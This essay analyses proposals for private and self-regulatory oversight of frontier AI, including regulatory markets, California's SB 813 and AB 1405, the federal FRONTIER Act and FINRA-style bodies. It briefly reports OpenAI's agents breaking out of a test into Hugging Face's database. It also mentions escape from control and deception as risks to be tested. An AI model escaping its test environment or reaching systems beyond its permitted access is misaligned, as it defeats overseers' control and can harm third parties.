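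Self-driving cars are a simple example. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, without telling manufacturers how to achieve it. For-profit or non-profit organisations that want to become private regulators must show that their methods would produce that outcome, and the government licenses several of them. Every manufacturer must buy the services of one, but it can compare prices and switch later. A regulator might collect data from its clients' cars, use machine learning to spot behaviour that leads to crashes, and demand a fix. It could also fine a client. The government tracks the accident rate of each regulator's clients, and it can suspend, restrict or revoke a regulator's licence if its clients' cars crash too often.

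The regulators must all reach the same outcome, so they are supposed to compete on reaching it cheaply and with little disruption, not on leniency. Clark and Hadfield distinguish this from self-regulation, in which the industry also decides what counts as success.

The design appeals to people who distrust the state because a contract can limit what a private regulator does with a company's sensitive data. Companies hesitate to give such data to officials because the government might misuse it. Clark and Hadfield also thought the government's job would be easier, because it might supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

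That last advantage disappears for frontier AI, where four American companies lead. Clark and Hadfield themselves warned that competition would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies built a particular kind of AI. If the government licensed three regulators for four developers, two of the regulators would probably have one client each, and either could lose all its income if that client left. Clark and Hadfield suggested limits on market share and rules that make switching easier, but neither measure would increase the number of clients.

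The safety of frontier AI is also harder to measure than road safety. Cars crash often enough for a government to compare regulators, but the disasters that people fear most from frontier models would be rare. If a good regulator's clients had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a bad regulator's clients had a 3% chance, the good regulator would have about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years, and the bad one about 74%. The government couldn't safely wait for accidents to reveal the difference, so it would have to test the regulators' work directly. Clark and Hadfield proposed something like this for drones, with officials trying to break into software that a private regulator had approved as secure.

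Hadfield and Clark (2026) restated the case in *Regulatory Markets*, a law journal article they had circulated as a draft in 2023. They described a technical deficit, in that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn laws into engineering requirements quickly. Governments often respond by leaving the details to industry standards bodies. This creates a democratic deficit, because private organisations then make choices about values that the public should make. Under regulatory markets, elected governments would choose the goals and private regulators would find the methods. Hadfield and Clark do not expect this to work everywhere.

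This division only partly addresses the fear of hostile priorities, because officials still set the goals, which involve most of the value judgments. Hadfield and Clark give "demographic representation" in hiring as an example of an outcome the government might choose. Dean Ball objected to equity aims in a voluntary government guide, and a licensed regulator would have to enforce such aims if the government chose them. A different administration could choose "ideological neutrality" instead.

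### Paying regulators to stay watchful

A private regulator also needs a reason to look hard for problems. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies which rewards would provide one, using evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when players copy the most successful ones. The players are AI companies, which can develop their systems safely or cut corners, and private regulators, which can invest in good detection or save the money. The government decides how to reward the regulators.

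Bova and colleagues recommended what they call "vigilant incentives", under which the government rewards a private regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. They warned that offering a bounty for each unsafe company caught can backfire, because companies learn how much effort their regulator makes and adjust their behaviour to match. A careful regulator's clients behave safely, so it earns no bounties.

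An example with invented numbers shows why this works better. Suppose that good detection costs a regulator 2 units and that every company cuts corners unless its regulator is careful. A careless regulator pays nothing for detection and catches one unsafe client in ten. The reward is 10 units in either scheme, and the government later discovers half of the cases that regulators miss.

| Reward scheme | Careful regulator earns | Careless regulator earns |
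|---|---|---|
| 10 for each unsafe client caught | −2 | 1 |
| 10 unless the government discovers a miss | 8 | 5.5 |

Under the bounty, the careful regulator loses money and eventually gives up or copies its rival. Under vigilant incentives, the careless regulator misses 90% of its unsafe clients, and the government discovers half of those misses. The careless regulator therefore loses its reward 45% of the time and earns 5.5 on average, which is less than the careful regulator earns.

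With these numbers, even under vigilant incentives, careful regulators do better than careless ones only if the government discovers more than about 22% of the misses. A government that licensed private regulators because it lacked technical staff would still need enough staff to catch their mistakes.

### Ball's voluntary version

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposed that private bodies, licensed and overseen by government, certify developers "on an opt-in basis". In return, certified developers would be protected from tort liability (civil lawsuits over harm) when customers misuse their models. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the result as a marketplace of standard-setting bodies, in which a developer needs to meet only one body's standard.

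Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital could sue the criminal, who may be impossible to find, but it could not recover its losses from the developer. The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless or deceitful. It would also apply only to misuse by customers, so it would offer little to a developer worried about a model causing harm by itself.

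Ball has other reasons for preferring private bodies besides his dislike of equity rules. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarizes the argument he shares with Hadfield and others, which is that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that rules fixed in advance cannot keep up with the technology. Private verifiers, they argue, would be closer to the technology, and competition would discipline them. Ball compares the arrangement to bank supervision.

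Competition could also lead private bodies to relax their standards to win clients. Ball proposes that the government audit the bodies periodically and revoke the licence of any that behave negligently, for example by ignoring a client's breaches. Because a developer's legal protection depends on a certificate from a licensed body, revocation could also expose that body's other clients to lawsuits. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a lax certifier, even if it charged less.

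That incentive works only if developers fear lawsuits. If certification costs a company $20 million a year and it expects lawsuits over misuse to cost $5 million, it will stay out. The companies most likely to stay out are those that expect to win in court or are too poor to be worth suing. Clark and Hadfield avoid this problem by making participation compulsory. Ball's version gives officials less power over a company that refuses to join, but it may leave some of the most dangerous developers with no overseer.

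A legal shield also shifts some of the cost of an accident to its victims. That may be fair if certification prevents enough accidents. But if the private body's standard is weak, victims lose their claims and get little extra safety in return, and the developer has less reason to do more than the standard requires.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's idea into model legislation and sponsored California's Senate Bill 813 (SB 813). The bill began in February 2025 as a proposal about how long occupational therapists should keep patient records. In March its author, the Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, replaced that text with an AI bill, a common manoeuvre in California. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB813* show what happened next.

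In the March version, the state attorney general would choose private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have to present a plan to mitigate dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and models that act autonomously or escape. Once chosen, an organisation could certify AI models and revoke the certificate of any that no longer met its requirements. Certification would give the developer an affirmative defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. If the hospital in the earlier example had sued, the developer could have defended itself by proving that its model was certified when the harm occurred.

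Amendments at the end of April 2025 weakened this protection to a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but the hospital could have won by proving otherwise. The amendments also required the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules and minimum requirements for the plans.

By 5 January 2026, the bill no longer included the presumption or gave the attorney general a role in choosing the private bodies. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a new state commission that would designate independent verification organisations (IVOs). Most American bills now use this term for government-approved private bodies that check AI developers.

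The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) explains the ambitious structure that the bill acquired in June. A seven-member commission would write two tiers of standards, one for meeting state law and a harder one for going well beyond it. IVOs would specialise in the harder tier. The governor was to appoint five of the seven members. Encode, an AI advocacy group, wanted the legislature to make some of the appointments so that no branch of government had undue influence. McNerney agreed to give the legislature two, in a small attempt to protect the standards from a hostile governor.

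Business groups objected to the commission for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could understand AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field the standards might cover. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedures, including public comment and court review. TechNet, a trade association, feared that states would adopt conflicting standards and pointed to similar proposals in Ohio and Connecticut.

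The final version of SB 813 dropped the commission and both tiers of standards, and gave the remaining work to the existing Government Operations Agency. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 37–0 on 30 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September. An AI Frontiers article written after the federal bill appeared in July had reported that SB 813 failed, but this was true only of the 2025 version it described, which included a liability shield and a role for the attorney general.

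### What California enacted

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write application requirements for IVOs, criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending or removing them. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge a developer market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

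The agency must also hold working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature. Each IVO must report annually on its methods, its governance and any funding changes that affect its independence. It can lose its designation for conflicts of interest, poor records, false statements, weak cybersecurity or failure to follow appropriate standards.

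More importantly, the law doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO, and it creates no certificate for a model. It also doesn't require the agency to set the outcomes that an AI system must achieve, which was the government's main job in Clark and Hadfield's design. California will therefore license verifiers without deciding how safe a model must be. The working groups can help identify existing standards, which may eventually fill some of the gap.

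A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, regulates the auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The Government Operations Agency must open a public registry for them by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with California law on AI. IVOs that carry out such audits will therefore need to register.

Registered auditors may not review their own work or have a financial interest that could impair their judgment. They cannot assign someone to audit a company if that person held a relevant job there in the previous 12 months. An auditor may not seek a job with the client during the audit. The enacted law dropped a rule in earlier versions that would have banned auditors from taking such a job for a year afterwards. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the requirements by following their profession's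 standards. If an auditor breaks the law, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

The two laws address a shortage of AI auditors. Industry groups opposing an earlier version of AB 1405 called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it had no standard procedures or rules of conduct. According to the Assembly committee, by July 2026 California legislators had included independent audit requirements in several AI bills but had enacted none of those requirements. A registry and a list of approved experts would make it easier to write an audit requirement later. On their own, though, they add little to what a developer could already do by hiring a consultant.

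### One developer's audit

A hypothetical frontier developer, Alder, wants outside confirmation of its safety work. It must already publish a safety framework under California's SB 53. In early 2028 the state publishes its criteria for IVOs. Plumb, a small company of former security testers, applies to become one, and the agency approves it. Alder could choose another IVO, an auditor with no designation, or no one, but it hires Plumb for a fixed fee.

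They schedule the audit for February 2029, so Plumb has to join the new registry first. Alder wants to know whether its internal controls meet the requirements of SB 53. Plumb interviews staff, reads test records and finds a problem. Alder promises in its framework to run a full set of hacking tests before each release, but the team ran them on an early version of its latest model and not on the final one.

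Under AB 1405, Plumb must give Alder a signed report that covers:

- what the audit examined and found, with supporting documents
- measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency, where appropriate
- whether Alder followed its own safety rules within the scope of the audit
- anything Plumb could not assess, including gaps in its access

Plumb has to keep the report and its evidence for at least ten years. Neither law requires Plumb to publish the report or send it to the state. Plumb's annual report covers how Plumb works and does not have to mention Alder. If Alder does nothing with the report and keeps selling the model, it breaks neither SB 813 nor AB 1405. The attorney general could still seek a penalty under SB 53 because Alder did not follow its published framework, but would need to learn about the problem from an investigation or a whistleblower.

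A year later, a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital, which sues. Under SB 813, an audit is relevant to such a case but not conclusive if the auditor followed a standard identified under the law. If Plumb had found nothing wrong, Alder's lawyers would cite the audit as a sign of care. Here the audit could hurt Alder, which paid for it, because the hospital's lawyers would want the jury to see that Alder knew about the missing tests and did nothing.

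A developer has some reason to hire an IVO if it expects good results, but if it suspects a problem, it has a reason to avoid an official finding. Alder still benefits from an audit, because Plumb may find a danger that Alder's staff missed, and customers or insurers may ask for an audit regardless of what the law requires. These benefits would be greatest for companies that already take safety seriously.

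### Connecticut and the federal bill

According to AI Frontiers, a broad AI law that Connecticut enacted in spring 2026 sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certification would help a company in court without giving it full protection, an arrangement closer to SB 813 as it stood in May 2025 than to the law California passed. Having so few verifiers limits the damage if the idea goes badly, but a small state may attract few frontier developers. Virginia has asked a state commission to study IVOs before deciding.

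The federal FRONTIER Act would go much further. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have had the Commerce Department's testing center license the IVOs. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint.

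The bill's requirements depend on a developer's size. A large frontier developer, which has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years, would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework is good enough. A company could pass the audit while following a weak framework, and only the IVO's assessment would expose the weakness.

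Unlike California's law, the FRONTIER Act sets an outcome, which is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and if the incident would involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. These terms leave little room for unrelated demands. But weighing benefits against risks is far vaguer than counting car accidents, and two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

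If Alder grew large enough for these rules to apply, Plumb would have to assess it at least every six months and send each report to Alder and the under secretary at the same time. Within 14 days, Alder would have to explain how it planned to respond to Plumb's recommendations. Plumb would then have a week to give its opinion of the plan, and Alder would have to pass that opinion to the under secretary. Alder would also have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

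If Plumb decided between reports that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to warn both parties. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary, but not Plumb, could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The bill lists no penalty for rejecting Plumb's ordinary recommendations, though the under secretary could write rules on when corrective action is compulsory. Clark and Hadfield's private regulators, by contrast, could fine their clients directly.

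The grounds for revoking an IVO's licence resemble vigilant incentives, because an IVO risks its licence by missing a danger but not by reporting one. The under secretary must revoke the licence if a model the IVO verified turns out not to meet the required level of safety, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. The under secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings, which gives the government a way to discover dangers the IVO missed before they cause an accident.

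The bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits, whereas Ball wanted to protect developers. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This protection should make it easier for small organisations to enter the market, since lawsuits over a single catastrophe could otherwise bankrupt them. It also removes one reason for IVOs to be careful, so their main remaining incentive would be the risk of losing their licence.

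State attorneys general could opt in to receive the IVOs' reports and bring their own cases, which would help if federal officials stopped enforcing the law. But a state's case would have to wait if the US attorney general sued over the same violations.

### Who chooses, and what they get

The proposals share the word "independent" but allocate power differently.

| Scheme | Who approves the verifier | Who picks it | Is joining compulsory? | What the developer gets |
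|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Hadfield | Government | The company | Yes | Permission to operate |
| Ball | Government | The developer | No | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse |
| California's SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | The developer | No | Evidence that a court may consider |
| Connecticut's pilot | Consumer protection department | Typically the developer | AI Frontiers mentions no duty | Some help in court |
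| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The developer | For very large developers | Compliance with the law |

In nearly every case the developer picks its own verifier, and usually pays it, which AI Frontiers considers the main flaw in the approach. The government always decides who can be a verifier, so an official with hostile priorities still has some influence, though how much depends on what the approval is worth. In California, an official who refused every application would do developers little harm, because they can operate without an IVO. In Ball's system, the same official could withhold valuable legal protection from the whole industry.

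Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could weaken oversight by refusing to license IVOs. Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the under secretary first licensed one with room for clients, so if none were ever licensed, the duty would never begin. The under secretary could also excuse some companies by raising the size thresholds, but could not lower them to cover more. These provisions should worry people who fear lax officials. The emergency orders are more relevant to the fear that officials will block harmless models, because the Secretary could issue them without an IVO's finding or the under secretary's agreement.

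The bill covers too few companies to support many verifiers, a problem Clark and Hadfield warned about. Its supporters see the narrow reach as a strength, and Representative Scott Franklin said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. The bill would have Congress's auditors report each year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the industry, which would reveal a failing market but not fix it.

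The FRONTIER Act was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). According to BillTrack50's summary, the act would override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, audits and incident reports. California's SB 813 might survive because it imposes no duties on developers. A bill that the Illinois legislature passed in May 2026 would be more vulnerable because it requires large frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year. If the act overrode it, federal law would replace the state's compulsory audits with IVO assessments that could not start until a federal official issued a licence.

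## Could the AI industry run its own regulator?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could choose among private verifiers licensed by a federal official. American stockbrokers, by contrast, must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that the brokerage industry funds and helps govern. In summer 2026 the head of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for frontier AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a version for the White House.

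### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that makes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, under the supervision of a government agency. Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Congress has used the same model for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. FINRA drafts rules, which bind every member with the force of law once the SEC approves them. FINRA's staff inspect firms and investigate possible violations. They can fine a firm or expel it, which for most brokers means leaving the business. A firm that objects can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has twelve public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with a member firm, and ten governors from the industry.

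The government had much less control at first. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 largely left the stock exchanges to govern themselves, as Frazier (2026) recounts in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. Self-regulation fell short, and in 1975 Congress subjected more of the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions to SEC approval or review. It also gave the SEC more power to change those rules and write its own. The courts have also favored more SEC oversight. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit concluded, at an early stage of *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case.

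Frazier expects an AI version to develop the same way, because the Constitution limits how much coercive power Congress can give private parties. The more power a private AI regulator had over developers, the more control a federal official would need over the regulator. This is a problem for anyone who wants a private regulator in order to limit officials' involvement.

### What was proposed in 2026

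Thomas suggested a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI in April. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal oversight, and Google's plan borrowed the structure of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's SRO. The proposed Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO) would set safety standards, review companies' procedures and oversee audits before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm*.

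Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed a standards body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model scoring above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it came from. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for cyber and biological dangers, signs of deception and attempts to bypass guardrails. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret ones so that developers could not tune their models to pass.

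Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year.

Much of the industry was receptive. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the plan and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to dangerous systems. Even David Sacks, who has generally opposed anything like a licensing regime, thought the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation. But requiring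 a model to pass a test before release is a form of licensing, whoever runs the test. Sacks may have been thinking only of the voluntary stage, or he may object less to licensing than to government officials doing it.

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator modelled on FINRA. The story, which also appeared in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), relied on unnamed sources. They said that the plan was meant to satisfy both banks worried about hacking and AI companies frustrated by the government's improvised restrictions in June, and that both industries would help set the standards. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet reviewed it.

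| | FINRA | Hassabis's plan | Treasury plan, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is taking part compulsory? | Yes, for brokerage firms | Not at first; later, for any frontier model deployed in the US | Unclear |
| Who pays? | The industry | Mostly the industry | Unclear |
| Who supervises? | The SEC | The federal government, with no agency named | The SEC or a Treasury official |
| Can it keep a product off the market? | It can expel a firm | Yes, once the tests are compulsory | Unclear |

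The Treasury plan then stalled. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in late August that officials had circulated a draft order calling for an SRO for companies that make state-of-the-art models. No public sign of progress has appeared since. The White House was also discussing having the government itself review models before launch. It met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia about this on 4 August but had no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

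### Who would supervise the regulator?

Bloomberg's sources said in July that the body would report to the SEC. Gadinis wrote in September that the Treasury wanted it to report to a Treasury official. Both could be right, since Bloomberg's sources warned that the plan might change and the administration has not published a draft. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Bessent eyed for Trump’s ‘AI czar’*, reported on 22 September that Treasury Secretary Bessent was under consideration to lead the administration's AI policy.

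Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the leaders of either the SEC or the Treasury, so Thomas thinks the choice between them should depend on expertise. Neither is ideal by that standard. The SEC knows how to supervise self-regulatory organizations (SROs) but cannot judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the Treasury has no more expertise in AI. Thomas would instead turn the Commerce Department's testing center, then called CAISI, into the supervisor. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission also supervises an SRO, the one for the electricity grid, so Kahn went too far in writing that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to SROs. Whichever agency was the supervisor, Congress would have to pass a law to make AI developers join an SRO.

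Under Thomas's design, a private board would keep the SRO independent. The president could not fire board members. Only the board could remove them, and their terms would last more than four years. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent ones, and the supervisor could veto the choice.

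This would make it hard for a president to take over the board quickly. But the industry governors could reject any candidate they thought too strict, and a hostile supervisor could veto one candidate after another. The supervisor would also have to approve every rule, and some courts have indicated that it must be able to edit the rules too. An official could therefore try to add a political neutrality test to a standard about biological weapons. Thomas would have Congress limit such edits to listed subjects, require public comment and written reasons, and let a court settle disputes. Congress could put the same limits on an ordinary agency, so the private board is the main extra protection.

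Frazier prefers several specialised bodies to one powerful regulator. A private evaluator for cyber risks might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. These bodies would write standards, test models and run audits. A federal agency would decide whether to punish a developer or block a model, or would review such decisions before they took effect. This fits the constitutional limits better, but it leaves the most dangerous power with the officials people distrust. It might also allow several officials, all answerable to the same president, to each block a release.

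### Would the industry go easy on itself?

FINRA's critics say it is too lenient with the firms that fund it. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" but labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting studied public records and found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding fault, but it is hard to explain why FINRA labeled no firms if it was looking carefully.

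FINRA oversees thousands of firms and can expel a small one with little effect on its own budget or the market. An AI regulator might have four important members. If they shared the costs equally, each would provide a quarter of the money, and blocking one company's models would remove a large part of the industry's output. Thomas would instead fund the regulator through a levy on companies that sell computing power, and they would pass the cost on to all their customers. That would dilute the influence of a developer like Anthropic more than that of Google, which both sells computing power and builds frontier models.

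Industry money would pay for the AI engineers that the government has not funded. Thomas puts the pay of a good one at roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, the testing center's $10 million budget would pay for ten engineers. An SRO with 200 would need $200 million a year, which the leading developers could easily afford. Congress could in theory give a public agency the same money and hiring freedom, but Thomas points out that it never has.

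Thomas also expects competition to make the regulator stricter, because each developer wants its rivals inspected. That is plausible when one company already meets a standard that another would find expensive to meet. It is less likely when all four companies would benefit from a weaker test, or from a rule that keeps out a fifth. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which protects start-ups until they become serious competitors, but his standards body would also decide where the frontier begins. Thomas would give that decision to the supervisor because existing members have a stake in it.

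Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, discussed self-regulation before financial crises in a September 2026 essay for the Roosevelt Institute. Supporters of a self-regulatory organization can reply that government regulators also failed to prevent the 2008 crisis, when the largest American banks had federal supervisors. This weakens the case for relying on officials alone, but it doesn't make self-regulation safer. Congress was able to strengthen the SEC after decades of experience, but an AI catastrophe might come before anyone had learned from smaller failures.

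In the Brookings article *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, judges oversight by whether it serves the public interest. Companies do have reason to neglect harms that fall on other people. But many who favour private oversight doubt that officials would pursue the public interest either, so they could accept Wheeler's criticism of the companies and still reject a government regulator. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio offers a compromise. He told Fortune that he understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary scheme, but wanted independent audits of whether companies meet the standards and a precise timetable for making the scheme compulsory.

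In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept FINRA as a reasonable starting point. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST. Their main condition is that different organisations, with different funding, should do three jobs that Hassabis would largely combine. Funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of serving the public would evaluate the models. One example is RAND, which has long done classified defence research, working with a civil liberties group.

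They set several other conditions:

- Developers would promise money and access to their models in the same multiyear agreement, including access to models they use only internally.
- A small group with security clearances would share intelligence about threats but would not write the tests. Rules made in advance would decide which findings are public, confidential or classified.
- Evaluators would have stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, so that the job did not become a stepping stone to a developer.
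- The body would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, because a single test result soon goes out of date.
- Allied governments and public-interest groups would have seats, and assessments of privacy and other rights would have protected funding.

The first condition requires a neutral source of funding. Congress could use its funding to control the specifications, and many accelerationists would distrust a philanthropy with links to effective altruism. The last condition would divide supporters of regulation. Nguyen and colleagues think the public will not trust a body that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality, but Dean Ball objected to this kind of broad agenda in NIST's guide. Google's plan concentrates on national security and public safety, and Tech Policy Press criticised the company for helping to define "what counts as an AI problem." Advocates worried about catastrophes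 might welcome that narrow focus, but those worried about discrimination would think it reflects the industry's own priorities.

### A standards board on the model of accounting

Gadinis proposes an independent board, instead of a federal regulator, to write the requirements for frontier developers, and auditors to check whether each company meets them. He argues that the companies have already built much of this system. Microsoft, for example, has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019 and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But the companies cannot provide independent confirmation that they follow their own procedures. OpenAI expected its nonprofit board to restrain its chief executive, and Gadinis says the board failed to do so.

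Gadinis's model is the international accounting board. In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write common standards, and for about 25 years it worked as a club. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. A reform in 2001 separated the board from the industry that funded it. Members now worked full-time, gave up their positions at firms, and were paid by a separate foundation. In 2009 securities regulators formed a monitoring board with one power, which Gadinis describes as a veto over the appointment of standard-setters. More precisely, the regulators approve the foundation's trustees, who appoint the standard-setters. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. The United States has its own, similar private board.

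Hostile officials have less power over this arrangement than over an SRO. A government can decline to adopt a standard or object to an appointment, but it cannot order the standard-setting board to write a particular rule. The monitoring board includes regulators from several places, so no single president controls it. The arrangement is still vulnerable to political pressure. During the banking crisis of October 2008, European officials pressed the standard-setting board to relax its rules on valuing financial assets, and it did so within days, without its usual consultation.

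The accountants' board also depended heavily on governments. The club reformed because it wanted something from the SEC, and companies follow the standards because the law in most places requires them to. A board for AI would need comparable pressure, perhaps from California, the European Union, insurers or large customers. It would also need to develop much faster, since the accountants took 28 years to separate their board from the profession.

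### The White House's preference for self-policing

By autumn 2026 the administration favoured something looser than FINRA or the accounting board. On 29 September Trump and the heads of several AI companies held a ceremony for a voluntary safety pact, which he called "almost a constitution". KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself on Safety*, an Associated Press story, found investors and founders in San Francisco delighted with the hands-off approach. It concluded that the country was further from governing AI than a few years earlier.

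Bessent did not want self-policing to reduce the companies' legal responsibility. He told CNBC on 21 September that the government would not become a "liability shield" for them (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He said a company could not warn of a 10% chance of extinction and then ask the government to take the liability. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he held OpenAI's management responsible. Bessent's position conflicts with Ball's proposal to protect certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Refusing that protection preserves victims' claims, but it removes an incentive that might persuade companies to join a voluntary scheme.

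Bessent also said of the companies, "They can slow down any time they want to." Each company can slow down on its own, but it is less clear that they can agree to do so together.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing a method for testing dangerous models carries fairly little legal risk, but four rivals who agree to delay their products look much more like a cartel, even if their reasons are good. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements of support do not by themselves prove an agreement, but a standards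 body that coordinated a slowdown, as Hassabis proposed, would give plaintiffs much better evidence.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Thomas wants Congress to write an exception for safety coordination into the law that creates the SRO. Even without an explicit exception, federal supervision can protect members from antitrust liability. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to brokers' fixed commissions because the SEC supervised them. That precedent would reassure AI companies, but it also shows that an SRO can protect an agreement that keeps prices high.

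Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026). Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which kinds of cooperation the government considers lawful, such as sharing test methods, without giving them general permission to coordinate. But the guidance would not stop private plaintiffs like the subscribers from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

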